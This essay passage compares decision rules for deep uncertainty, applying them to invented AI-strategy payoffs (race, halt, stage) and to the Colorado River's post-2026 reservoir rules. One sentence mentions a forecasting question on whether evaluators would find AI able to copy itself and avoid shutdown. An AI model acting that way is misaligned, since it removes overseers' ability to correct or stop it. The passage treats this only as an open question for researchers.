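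For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

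This lack of movement isn't unusual. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament hadn't materially changed either side's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, and only about a third reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

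Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on a good deal. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years.

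The two groups disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

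Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Expected changes are small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% risk already contributes 0.1% to their current estimate.

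Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the earlier tournament with what had happened by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. However, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-run risk. A decision-maker in 2026 therefore has to choose a strategy without knowing which group is right.

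### Three strategies and two kinds of AI

The following scores are invented, but they make it possible to see what each decision rule does with the disagreement.

| Strategy | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 |
| Halt | 10 | 10 |
| Staged development | 90 | 50 |

Staged development loses 10 points to delay if AI is safe. If AI is dangerous, developers notice in time, stop, and keep the benefits of the safer systems they have already built.

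Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend first discarding every "dominated" option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Staging scores higher than halting in both columns, so this step eliminates halting. Almost everyone accepts this step, but Dominitz and Manski think no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining options.

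If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, racing has an expected score of 100 − 100p and staging has 90 − 40p. Racing is better when p is below 16.7%, and staging is better above that. Racing scores 99.9 and staging 90.0 at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, while racing scores 80 and staging 82 at the concerned group's 20%, so the two groups would choose differently even if they agreed on every score in the table.

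The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, regardless of p. The worst case is 0 for racing, 10 for halting and 50 for staging, so staging is the maximin choice.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option's score falls short of the best available in the same scenario. If AI is safe, the best score is 100, so the regrets are 0 for racing, 90 for halting and 10 for staging. If AI is dangerous, the best score is 50, and the regrets are 50, 40 and 0. The maximum regret is 50 for racing, 90 for halting and 10 for staging, so staging is also the best choice under this rule.

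Some of the sceptics would probably have rejected the table. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Under expected value, that holds only if the cutoff is below 1%. With the other scores unchanged, a cutoff that low requires staging to lower the score by no more than about half a point when AI is safe, instead of 10. People who disagree greatly about the risk can therefore agree on a cautious policy if they think caution sacrifices little.

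### When the stop fails

Staging scores 50 when AI is dangerous only if developers detect the danger and can stop. If they miss it or a rival continues development, and staging scores only 5 as a result, halting is no longer dominated and the recommendations change.

Maximin now favours halting, because its worst case is 10, compared with 5 for staging and 0 for racing. Under minimax regret, racing and staging tie, each with a largest regret of 10. Expected value favours racing over staging until the risk reaches 67%. Both groups would therefore race under this rule, although one of them puts the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 20%.

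Intermediate cases are more realistic. If the stop works with probability q, staging has an expected score of 5 + 45q when AI is dangerous, and the cutoff is

p* = 10 / (15 + 45q).

If a stop has even odds of succeeding, the cutoff is 27%, so racing would still be the better choice for the concerned group, whose figure is 20%. Staging becomes the better choice for that group only if the stop works at least 78% of the time. The assumed power to stop therefore matters as much as the choice of decision rule, and whether AI developers have that power is an empirical question.

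### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The economist John Harsanyi made the standard objection to maximin in 1975. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious local job and an excellent one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago could crash, so under maximin they should take the tedious job, however safe flying is. In the version of the table where the stop fails, following maximin likewise means giving up 80 points in the safe case to gain 5 in the dangerous one, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion.

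Defenders reply that maximin is meant only for special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that it is reasonable when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He added that only realistic outcomes should count. The AI case arguably meets the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful because halting guarantees only 10 points in the table, and most people would care a great deal about the cures and wealth that could raise this to 90. The argument for maximin is stronger when staging guarantees 50.

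Gardiner was defending a version of the precautionary principle. In the form governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law, places AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that such a risk could in theory still require precautionary regulation.

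The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because inaction and regulation have risks too. Halting AI, for example, would delay new medicines. Sunstein's alternative, an "anti-catastrophe principle", applies only to the worst scenarios under uncertainty, and it requires regulators to consider what would be lost by preventing those scenarios. This principle does not forbid everything, but it brings back the comparison of losses and risks that a simple rule was supposed to avoid.

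### What regret leaves out

Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin because it counts missed benefits as well as disasters. Its main weakness is that an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. In the version where the stop fails, racing and staging tie with a largest regret of 10 each, while halting's is 90. If halting is removed from the list, the best available score when AI is dangerous drops from 10 to 5. Racing's largest regret then falls to 5 while staging's stays at 10, so the rule recommends racing.

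A defender of this rule can reply that regret should depend on what was possible, because racing towards a disaster is a worse mistake when people could have avoided it. That is reasonable if halting is a real option. If humanity has no practical way to halt, halting shouldn't be in the table, so an analyst who uses this rule must first decide whether a halt is politically feasible.

Both rules also depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose a table has separate columns for a stop that works and a stop that fails. Maximin chooses halting, however unlikely the failure, because staging could still score 5. Minimax regret chooses staging because its regret never exceeds 10. Racing has a regret of 50 in the column where the stop works.

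### Averaging the two groups

One way to deal with the disagreement is to average the forecasts. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which is below the 16.7% cutoff, so averaging favours racing even when the stop works. The average would reach the cutoff only if the concerned group's forecast received 83% of the weight.

Averaging forecasts has worked well on ordinary questions. In the earlier tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But when forecasters split into two separate groups, the median can be far from the typical forecast in either group. At the end of the collaboration, the sceptics' highest forecast was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%, and the median of all 22 forecasts was 2.2%. The median fell between the groups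 only because the researchers had recruited equal numbers from each side.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that the right way to combine experts' forecasts depends on whether the experts have separate evidence. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, he describes logarithmic pooling, which in effect averages the logarithms of their odds. This method gives 1.7% for the two groups' final medians, about a sixth of the simple average of 10%. Since the participants spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, the lower figure is at least as defensible as the simple average.

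Lohn also thinks a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. He separates the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. A sceptic might assign these 0.05%, 49.95% and 50%, while a concerned expert might assign 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%. To calculate a probability, Lohn leaves out ignorance and divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence, which gives 0.1% for the sceptic and 25% for the concerned expert. These were the two groups' starting medians, so in principle the groups could have agreed completely about the evidence for catastrophe.

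They probably didn't, given what each side said about slow change and extinct species. But a policymaker would want to know whether 25% reflects strong evidence of danger or a near-total lack of evidence. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, but their answers are still hard to combine. In one of his examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. Their combined confidence is 32% if each expert assigns the remainder to ignorance, but about 4% if each assigns it to confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

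### Unknown odds and the most pessimistic forecast

People often treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases, they choose the bet whose odds they know. But no single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

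Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised this behaviour in 1989 as maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker considers a set of probabilities instead of one, finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and chooses the option with the highest minimum. In the urn, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so a bet on black has no chance of winning in the worst case, while a bet on red always has a one-in-three chance.

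For AI, the set of forecasts might run from 0.12% to 20%. Racing's lowest expected score is 80. Staging's is 82 if the stop works and 73 if it fails, so maxmin expected utility favors staging in the first case and racing in the second. Maximin would favor halting because it ranks options by their worst outcome. Maxmin expected utility ranks them by their expected score under the worst forecast, and even that forecast makes safe AI four times as likely as dangerous AI.

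Critics object that this gives the most pessimistic forecaster control of the decision. If the stop fails, adding one person who puts the risk at 99% changes the recommendation from racing to halting, whatever the others think. Defenders usually reply that the set should contain only forecasts the evidence can support, and that a decision-maker can also give some weight to the best case. However, the participants in the collaboration couldn't agree on what the evidence supports, so choosing the set would restart their argument.

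Minimax regret can also be applied to forecasts instead of outcomes. When the stop works, racing has an expected shortfall of 2 points relative to staging if the risk is 20%, and staging has an expected shortfall of 9.9 points relative to racing if the risk is 0.12%. Racing therefore has the smaller maximum expected shortfall. Applying minimax regret to outcomes favoured staging, because the regret of 50 from a disaster counted in full rather than in proportion to its probability.

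### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Someone who is confident about the probabilities can still be cautious under risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). This rule takes an option's worst score and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely the improvement is. In ordinary expected utility, the weight equals the probability. A cautious person uses a lower weight, such as the probability squared, so that a 90% chance counts as 81%.

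At a 10% risk, racing is then worth 81 points and staging is worth 50 + 0.81 × 40 = 82.4. The cutoff for racing falls from 16.7% to 8.7%, so staging now scores higher at the simple average of the two groups' forecasts. If the stop fails, the cutoff falls from 67% to 42%, and racing still scores higher at that average.

This theory breaks an axiom of expected utility, under which a possible result shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Critics argue that someone who breaks the axiom can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they needed to be. Buchak replies that a person may reasonably care about a gamble's outcomes as a whole, including whether it guarantees a decent minimum, and that averages over many gambles matter less in a choice that happens once. Her reply fits decisions about human survival well. But the theory leaves open how cautious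 to be, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that if some possible futures are worse than extinction, enough risk aversion could favour hastening extinction to avoid them.

### Imprecise probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range, such as 0.12% to 20%, with no best estimate inside it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues for reporting a range whenever the data and credible assumptions can't support a single figure. He thinks policymakers can make reasonable decisions without choosing among theories that fit the evidence equally well.

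Under the maximality rule, one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. When the stop works, racing is better at 0.12% and staging is better at 20%, so the rule allows both. When the stop fails, racing is better across the whole range, so the rule recommends it. The following table compares the rules.

| Rule | Stop works | Stop fails |
|---|---|---|
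| Expected value at 0.12% | Race | Race |
| Expected value at 20% | Stage | Race |
| Expected value at the 10% average | Race | Race |
| Maximin | Stage | Halt |
| Minimax regret over outcomes | Stage | Race or stage |
| Maxmin expected utility, 0.12–20% | Stage | Race |
| Minimax regret over forecasts, 0.12–20% | Race | Race |
| Risk-weighted utility at 10%, squared weights | Stage | Race |
| Maximality, 0.12–20% | Race or stage | Race |

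Racing does so well in the last column partly because the present scores only 10. If halting scored 90, it would do at least as well as staging, whether AI was safe or dangerous, and better than racing at any risk above 10%.

The maximality rule discards much of the information that a probability range is meant to preserve, because only the two ends of the range affect its answer. *A note against the maximality rule*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of someone who puts the chance that an AI pause would reduce existential risk at between 45% and 65%. The rule allows that person to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing, even though most of the range favours support. In the example with the two groups, racing is better across 83% of the range when the stop works, but this does not change the rule's answer.

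Probability ranges can also lead people to refuse a guaranteed gain. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $5. But someone who puts the event's probability only between 20% and 80% can turn down both bets without inconsistency, since each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. Defenders of imprecise probabilities answer that a sensible person would look ahead and judge the two bets together. Elga challenges them to explain why having refused the first bet should affect the choice about the second.

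### Whether anybody can compare the options

Some philosophers think the range of reasonable probabilities is so wide for very distant consequences that no option can be ranked above the others. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argued that people who care about all the long-run effects of their donations may have no reason to prefer a highly effective malaria charity to one that grants the wishes of sick children. Nobody knows how saving lives today will affect the distant future, and if the range is wide enough, the maximality rule permits either donation.

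Anthony DiGiovanni extends this to possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues for sometimes refusing to say which of two outcomes is more likely. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies this to people who count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. It argues that they can prefer one action to another only if they have reason to think that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. DiGiovanni thinks people understand those consequences too poorly to have such a reason. For example, work to make AI safer does good under some reasonable assumptions and harm under others, and any way of weighing those assumptions is arbitrary.

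*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that we can't assume unknown benefits and harms cancel out and decide on the known effects alone, because not knowing which way the unknown effects point is different from knowing that they are balanced. Whenever people discover a new consequence, it also changes what they should expect from the ones they haven't discovered, so the unknown effects would no longer be expected to cancel out.

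DiGiovanni's critics have had limited success in changing his mind. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe a competition that drew 76 essays on the subject. Elliott Thornley won with an argument that some options can be ruled out even with imprecise probabilities. For example, suppose the table also included a weaker staged plan that scores 91 if AI is safe and 40 if it is dangerous. This plan beats staging when the risk is 0.12% and racing when it is 20%, so neither rules it out under maximality. But tossing a coin to decide between racing and staging scores an average of 95 if AI is safe and 25 if it is dangerous, which is better than the weaker plan at every risk from 0.12% to 20%. Thornley's test therefore rules out the weaker plan, but both racing and staging survive. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but said that their minds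 had not significantly changed. One of them, Jesse Clifton, objected that an option can survive Thornley's test by being best under one set of probabilities, even if it is terrible under another.

The case for acting on a best guess is that people can't avoid choosing, since halting, racing and leaving the decision to others are all choices, and a guess even slightly better than chance should improve the choice on average. The limits of a range are also often as arbitrary as a single number. For example, 0.12% and 20% are only the medians of two small groups' estimates of AI risk, and no evidence establishes them as the lowest and highest reasonable estimates. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose isn't an impartial reason for any particular choice, and that success in forecasting near-term events is poor evidence that guesses about the whole future are better than chance.

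That reply is more convincing for the distant future than for most decisions about AI. DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who can't compare total consequences. A government that mainly wants its citizens to survive the century doesn't need to know how AI will affect the rest of the universe. It can act on a best guess and check how wrong that guess would have to be to change the decision. In the table, a guess of 10% favours racing. It would have to be about 7 percentage points too low to favour staging if the stop works, or 57 points too low if the stop fails.

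## The Colorado River and robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) is a systematic way to check how wrong a best guess would have to be to change a decision. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed it around 2000. The Colorado River is a good test of RDM because planners there have used it since 2012 and the US government issued new rules for the river in August 2026.

### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

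*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the usual analysis backwards, starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it fails. One of its examples is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, whose 25-year plan from 2005 ignored climate change.

First, the people with a stake in the decision set out their goals, the actions open to them and what they are unsure about, and agree on a model that connects these. The agency counted its plan as a failure in any case where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

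Analysts then simulate the plan in many futures. RAND tested the agency's plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency would meet its recycling and groundwater goals. The plan failed in 120 of them.

The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search for the conditions that separate failures from successes. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the simulated futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one variable's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. The result is a short description of the conditions under which the plan mostly fails, such as "rainfall down by at least 10%". The agency faced high costs only when three conditions held at once: rainfall fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less water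 seeped into the aquifers, and climate change affected imports more than expected.

Finally, the parties compare possible remedies, revise the plan and test it again. The agency could keep its near-term actions but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and respond if the gap passed a set threshold. This change alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also added recycling and stored water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. A longer list of immediate investments would have removed nearly all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

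### The 2012 study of the Colorado

The Colorado supplies water to about 40 million people in the south-western US and Mexico. Most of its stored water sits in two reservoirs, Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the river's natural flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The bureau, the federal agency that runs the dams, has invested in better predictions since 2004, but they have improved little.

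RAND applied RDM to the river for the bureau's 2012 Basin Study. The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, for a total of 23,508 futures. RAND found that Lake Mead was likely to fall below an elevation of 1,000 feet if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow over the driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. The river has been drier than that since 2000.

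The study compared four packages of measures, such as conservation, water recycling and desalination, without choosing one. RAND's analysts also used a computer to find the best set of measures for each of many futures. The study's advice, which was not binding, was that measures in most of these sets were good candidates for immediate action and that the others could wait until it was clearer how the river was changing.

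### Testing rules for the years after 2026

The main rules for sharing Colorado River shortages date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation compared several plans to replace them using what it calls decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), a family of methods that includes RDM. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of the January draft, describes 1,200 futures for each plan, made by combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. The draft contains more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability, covering 17 resources.

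The final version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), came out in July and uses 400 futures. It measures robustness as the share of futures in which a plan meets a goal. For Lake Powell, the goal is to stay above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and may not be able to release water reliably. The goal for Lake Mead is 975 feet, which leaves a margin above the level at which Hoover Dam stops generating.

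| Plan | Largest planned yearly cut in deliveries (million acre-feet) | Futures in which Lake Powell meets its goal, 2027–2039 | Futures in which Lake Mead meets its goal, 2027–2039 | Average flow at which Lake Powell is likely to miss its goal, 2027–2036 (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 or less |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 or less |
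| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% | 12.5 or less |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 or less |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 or less |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 or less |

(Supply Driven has two figures for Lake Mead because the bureau tested two ways of dividing the cuts.)

The last column comes from scenario discovery. For the draft, the bureau tested 15 measures of river flow, such as the driest single year and the wettest decade, to see which best predicted failure. The final version gives a threshold for average flow over the next ten years, which people can compare with past flows. The river averaged 12.1 million acre-feet a year from 2016 to 2025, so another decade like that would probably push Lake Powell below 3,500 feet under the Supply Driven plan.

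The preferred plan's threshold of 10.1 million is about 15% below the average for the driest decade on record, so the bureau considers it "reasonably unlikely" that Lake Powell will miss its goal under this plan in the next ten years. But the same plan fails in 42% of the futures by 2039, while fewer than a quarter of the futures are as dry as 10.1 million over ten years. The three extra years explain some of the difference, but many of the failures must happen in wetter futures, presumably because the reservoirs start so low that a few dry years in a row are enough to cause a failure.

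The plans that best protect Lake Powell rely on larger cuts in deliveries and smaller releases from the lake. In critically dry futures, where the flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet, Maximum Operational Flexibility keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 87% of months, compared with 62% for the preferred plan and 20% for Basic Coordination. But none of the plans is robust if the river becomes dry enough, because even the three most protective plans leave Lake Mead below 975 feet in about half of months or more.

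### Effects on the decision and the bargaining

The analysis changed the list of options. In late 2023 the bureau launched a website where anyone could design a set of operating rules and test it in thousands of futures. By November 2025 it had 791 registered users. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) reports more than 500 strategies by March 2026, although the bureau didn't treat them as formal input. The website strongly influenced Maximum Operational Flexibility and helped two federal agencies set the goals behind the Lake Powell rules in Enhanced Coordination. Those two plans were the most robust for Lake Powell.

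The government chose neither, and its preferred plan is a ten-year framework that sets outer limits, including cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year for the states around Lake Mead, and leaves the actual rules to be written about every two years. The bureau defends it as a balance between protecting the dams and limiting the harm to water users. The simulations showed that balance but didn't determine it. In Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, John Berggren, a conservation policy expert who helped design parts of Maximum Operational Flexibility, suggested that the government also studied so many plans because it wanted its environmental review to cover whatever decision it ended up making.

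There is less evidence that the analysis changed the states' bargaining. After more than four years of talks, the states still had no long-term agreement, although an article reposted by Coyote Gulch (2025) described the method as bringing "a radically different style of thinking to the negotiating table". Native News Online's *Feds release draft long-term plans for Colorado River management* explains that Arizona, California and Nevada want all seven states to share mandatory cuts in dry years. The four upstream states reply that they already use much less water and shouldn't face additional cuts.

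The Interior Department (2026), which oversees the bureau, adopted the framework and the rules for 2027 and 2028 on 21 August, when the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply from the river, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). Von Kaenel's *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (2026) reports that the decision broke the deadlock by placing the immediate burden on the downstream states and could lead to a legal fight between states. A news report quoted in SEJ's *Interior Posts Colorado River Plan With ‘Draconian’ Cuts For Arizona* (2026) says the plan breaks the dispute into smaller chunks "without resolving any of the fundamental disputes".

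RDM is meant to help people with different expectations agree on what to do. On the Colorado, however, the central dispute was about who should use less water. Simulations can show how much water the region needs to save, but not who should give it up. The Inland Empire agency had an easier problem because it could change its own plan.

The bureau says that the probability forecasts in previous plans understated the danger and contributed to poor protection against the drought, and it credits the method with correcting this mistake. This is a good reason to test plans against worse droughts than the forecasts predict. The new rules don't take effect until 2027, so we don't yet know whether they will work.

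### What robust satisficing requires

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine the reasoning behind RDM in *Tough enough?* (2020). They focus on robust satisficing, the rule that RDM's developers tend to recommend for choosing a strategy. In one of the developers' definitions, a robust strategy has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, judged by several measures of value. The definition doesn't specify how small the regret must be, so decision-makers have to choose a limit.

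Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish two versions of the rule. In the first, a planner checks whether a strategy's results are acceptable in many different futures. This version is an alternative to rules such as maximin. In the second, the planner checks whether the strategy's expected value is acceptable under many different probabilities. That version is an alternative to rules for imprecise probabilities, such as maxmin expected utility.

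The two versions can give different results. In the earlier invented example where a stop works, racing scores 100 if AI is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, while staged development scores 90 and 50. If the minimum acceptable score is 50, only staged development passes in both futures. But for any chance of danger between 0.12% and 20%, racing has an expected score of at least 80 and staged development at least 82, so both easily pass under the second version.

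A decision maker can seek robustness without satisficing, so satisficing needs a separate argument. Martin Starr proposed the "domain criterion" in the 1960s, and it helped inspire RDM. Under this criterion, a decision maker considers every possible assignment of probabilities and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them. The aim is robustness, but the decision maker is still choosing the best option rather than an acceptable one.

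One such argument is that some minimum standards mark real thresholds. Keeping Lake Powell above the level at which the dam stops working matters far more than raising an already safe lake by ten feet. Another is that people who can't agree on what would be best may still agree on what would be unacceptable. But a pass-or-fail measure discards information about how badly a plan fails. Under the bureau's measure, a plan that leaves Lake Powell one foot too low for one month is rated the same as a plan that leaves it almost empty for a decade.

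It is also unclear whether RDM is supposed to replace expected utility. Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish a standard that defines the right choice from a procedure that helps people choose well. RDM's developers mostly defend it as a procedure. They recommend expected utility when risks are well understood, and they have written that RDM "does not determine the best strategy". They also accept the need to test empirically whether RDM improves decisions. In 2020, Mogensen and Thorstad thought the methods were too new to have a suitable track record.

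### Probabilities hidden in the choice of futures

The bureau calls its approach non-probabilistic. However, its robustness score has the same form as an expected utility. Suppose there are N futures, each with probability 1/N, and utility is 1 if a plan meets its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The plan's expected utility is then

(1/N) × (number of futures in which it meets the goal),

which is the share of futures in which it succeeds. The preferred plan's 58% for Lake Powell is therefore an expected utility of 0.58, on the assumption that all 400 futures are equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues recognised this equivalence in 1972, when they proposed a similar measure of robustness.

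Starr's domain criterion gives equal weight to probabilities instead of futures, which causes the same problem. In the example where a stop works, racing is better across 83% of the range if the analyst considers chances of danger from 0.12% to 20%, but staging is better across 83% of the range from 0% to 100%, so the choice of range effectively determines the strategy.

The bureau also had to decide which futures to count. Its 400 sequences of river flow came from five sources:

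- 36 reuse flows recorded since 1988.
- 64 come from climate models.
- 100 continue the drying trend with larger swings between wet and dry years.
- 50 rearrange the flows of a severe 16th-century drought, which researchers reconstructed from ancient evidence.
- 150 combine older climate projections with the pattern of wet and dry years in that longer record.

An algorithm picked the sequences in the last two groups to be as different as possible from each other and from the rest. This gives unusual futures more weight than a random sample would. Before making the last selection, the bureau removed 996 very wet sequences from a pool of 5,600, because it considered their high flows "dubious" and didn't want them to make the whole set wetter. The bureau may well be right, but it was judging which futures are likely.

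The bureau replies that it uses the scores to rank plans, not to predict how often they will succeed. This is a fairly good answer for Lake Powell alone. A plan that holds back more water will usually keep the lake higher whatever the river does, so in most futures where the most protective plan fails, the others will fail too. Giving some futures more weight would then change the percentages but not the ranking. The answer is weaker when the bureau has to weigh fuller reservoirs against larger cuts, because the case for accepting the cuts depends on how likely the dry futures are.

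A better answer within RDM is to leave probabilities until the end. Analysts first use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which a plan fails, and then people can ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. In the AI example, the analyst would report that racing is better if the risk is below 16.7%. That cutoff stays the same whatever range the analyst samples.

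Lempert and colleagues describe a case in which this changed the analysis. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would cover none of the uninsured losses, and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive for taxpayers. They would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

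This approach still requires a judgement about probability, but the judgement covers only a few important quantities and everyone can see it. For example, the bureau treats failure as unlikely because the river has never been that dry for a decade. In the same document, the bureau estimates that 2017–2026 will be the driest ten-year period on record, at about 11.5 million acre-feet a year, so the past may be a poor guide.

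In practice, RDM works better as a supplement to expected utility than as a replacement for it. It can show which probabilities matter and help people find plans they had not considered. When several plans remain and each does better in different futures, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each future.

### No agreed model of AI development

RDM is harder to apply to AI because there is no equivalent of the river model. A reservoir's level depends on how much water enters and leaves it, and the bureau has flow records going back to 1906. The states can disagree about who should take the cuts while agreeing on the basics of how a reservoir fills. A model of AI strategy would have to connect the speed of development, safety research and the behaviour of rivals to the chance of catastrophe. Experts disagree even about whether slowing down would raise or lower that chance.

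RDM doesn't require a model that predicts accurately. In a study from 2000 that Mogensen and Thorstad use as an example, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with a combination of taxes and subsidies for cleaner technology. They simulated an economy in which businesses learned about new technologies from each other, and tested the policies in 1,611 futures. Mid-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten, but Robalino and Lempert could still conclude that the combination did better unless climate damage was low or new technologies spread easily without help.

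Robalino and Lempert ruled out implausible futures by keeping only those in which the model reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and by not letting new technologies spread faster than any had in the past. AI researchers can check a model against past spending, computing power and test scores, but not against past AI catastrophes. The part of the model that matters most for choosing between racing and halting would therefore have the least evidence behind it.

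Researchers have made some early attempts to build such models. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, mapped how disagreements about AI risk depend on one another and aimed to eventually quantify them. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI released GATE, a model that simulates how investment in computing power leads to automation and economic growth, but it wasn't built to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Gan's model comes closer because it connects safety research and delay to the chance of losing control, but it covers only one company.

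Nobody seems to have published a full RDM study of AI development. Such a study could begin with several competing models, including some in which delay makes AI safer and some in which it gives a more reckless developer the lead. Analysts would test versions of racing, halting and staged development in every model and look for the conditions that make each strategy fail. If staging failed in every model whenever developers missed the warning signs, for example, that would be a strong reason to invest in better tests before relying on a staged plan.

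Such a study could also give false confidence. Testing a strategy in a million futures adds little if every model leaves out the same danger, and choosing which models to include would bring back the problem of hidden weights. The scores would be controversial too. The parties on the Colorado could measure failure in feet of water, but people who disagree about the value of the present or of future generations won't accept the same minimum standard for an AI strategy.

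## London's water supply and info-gap theory

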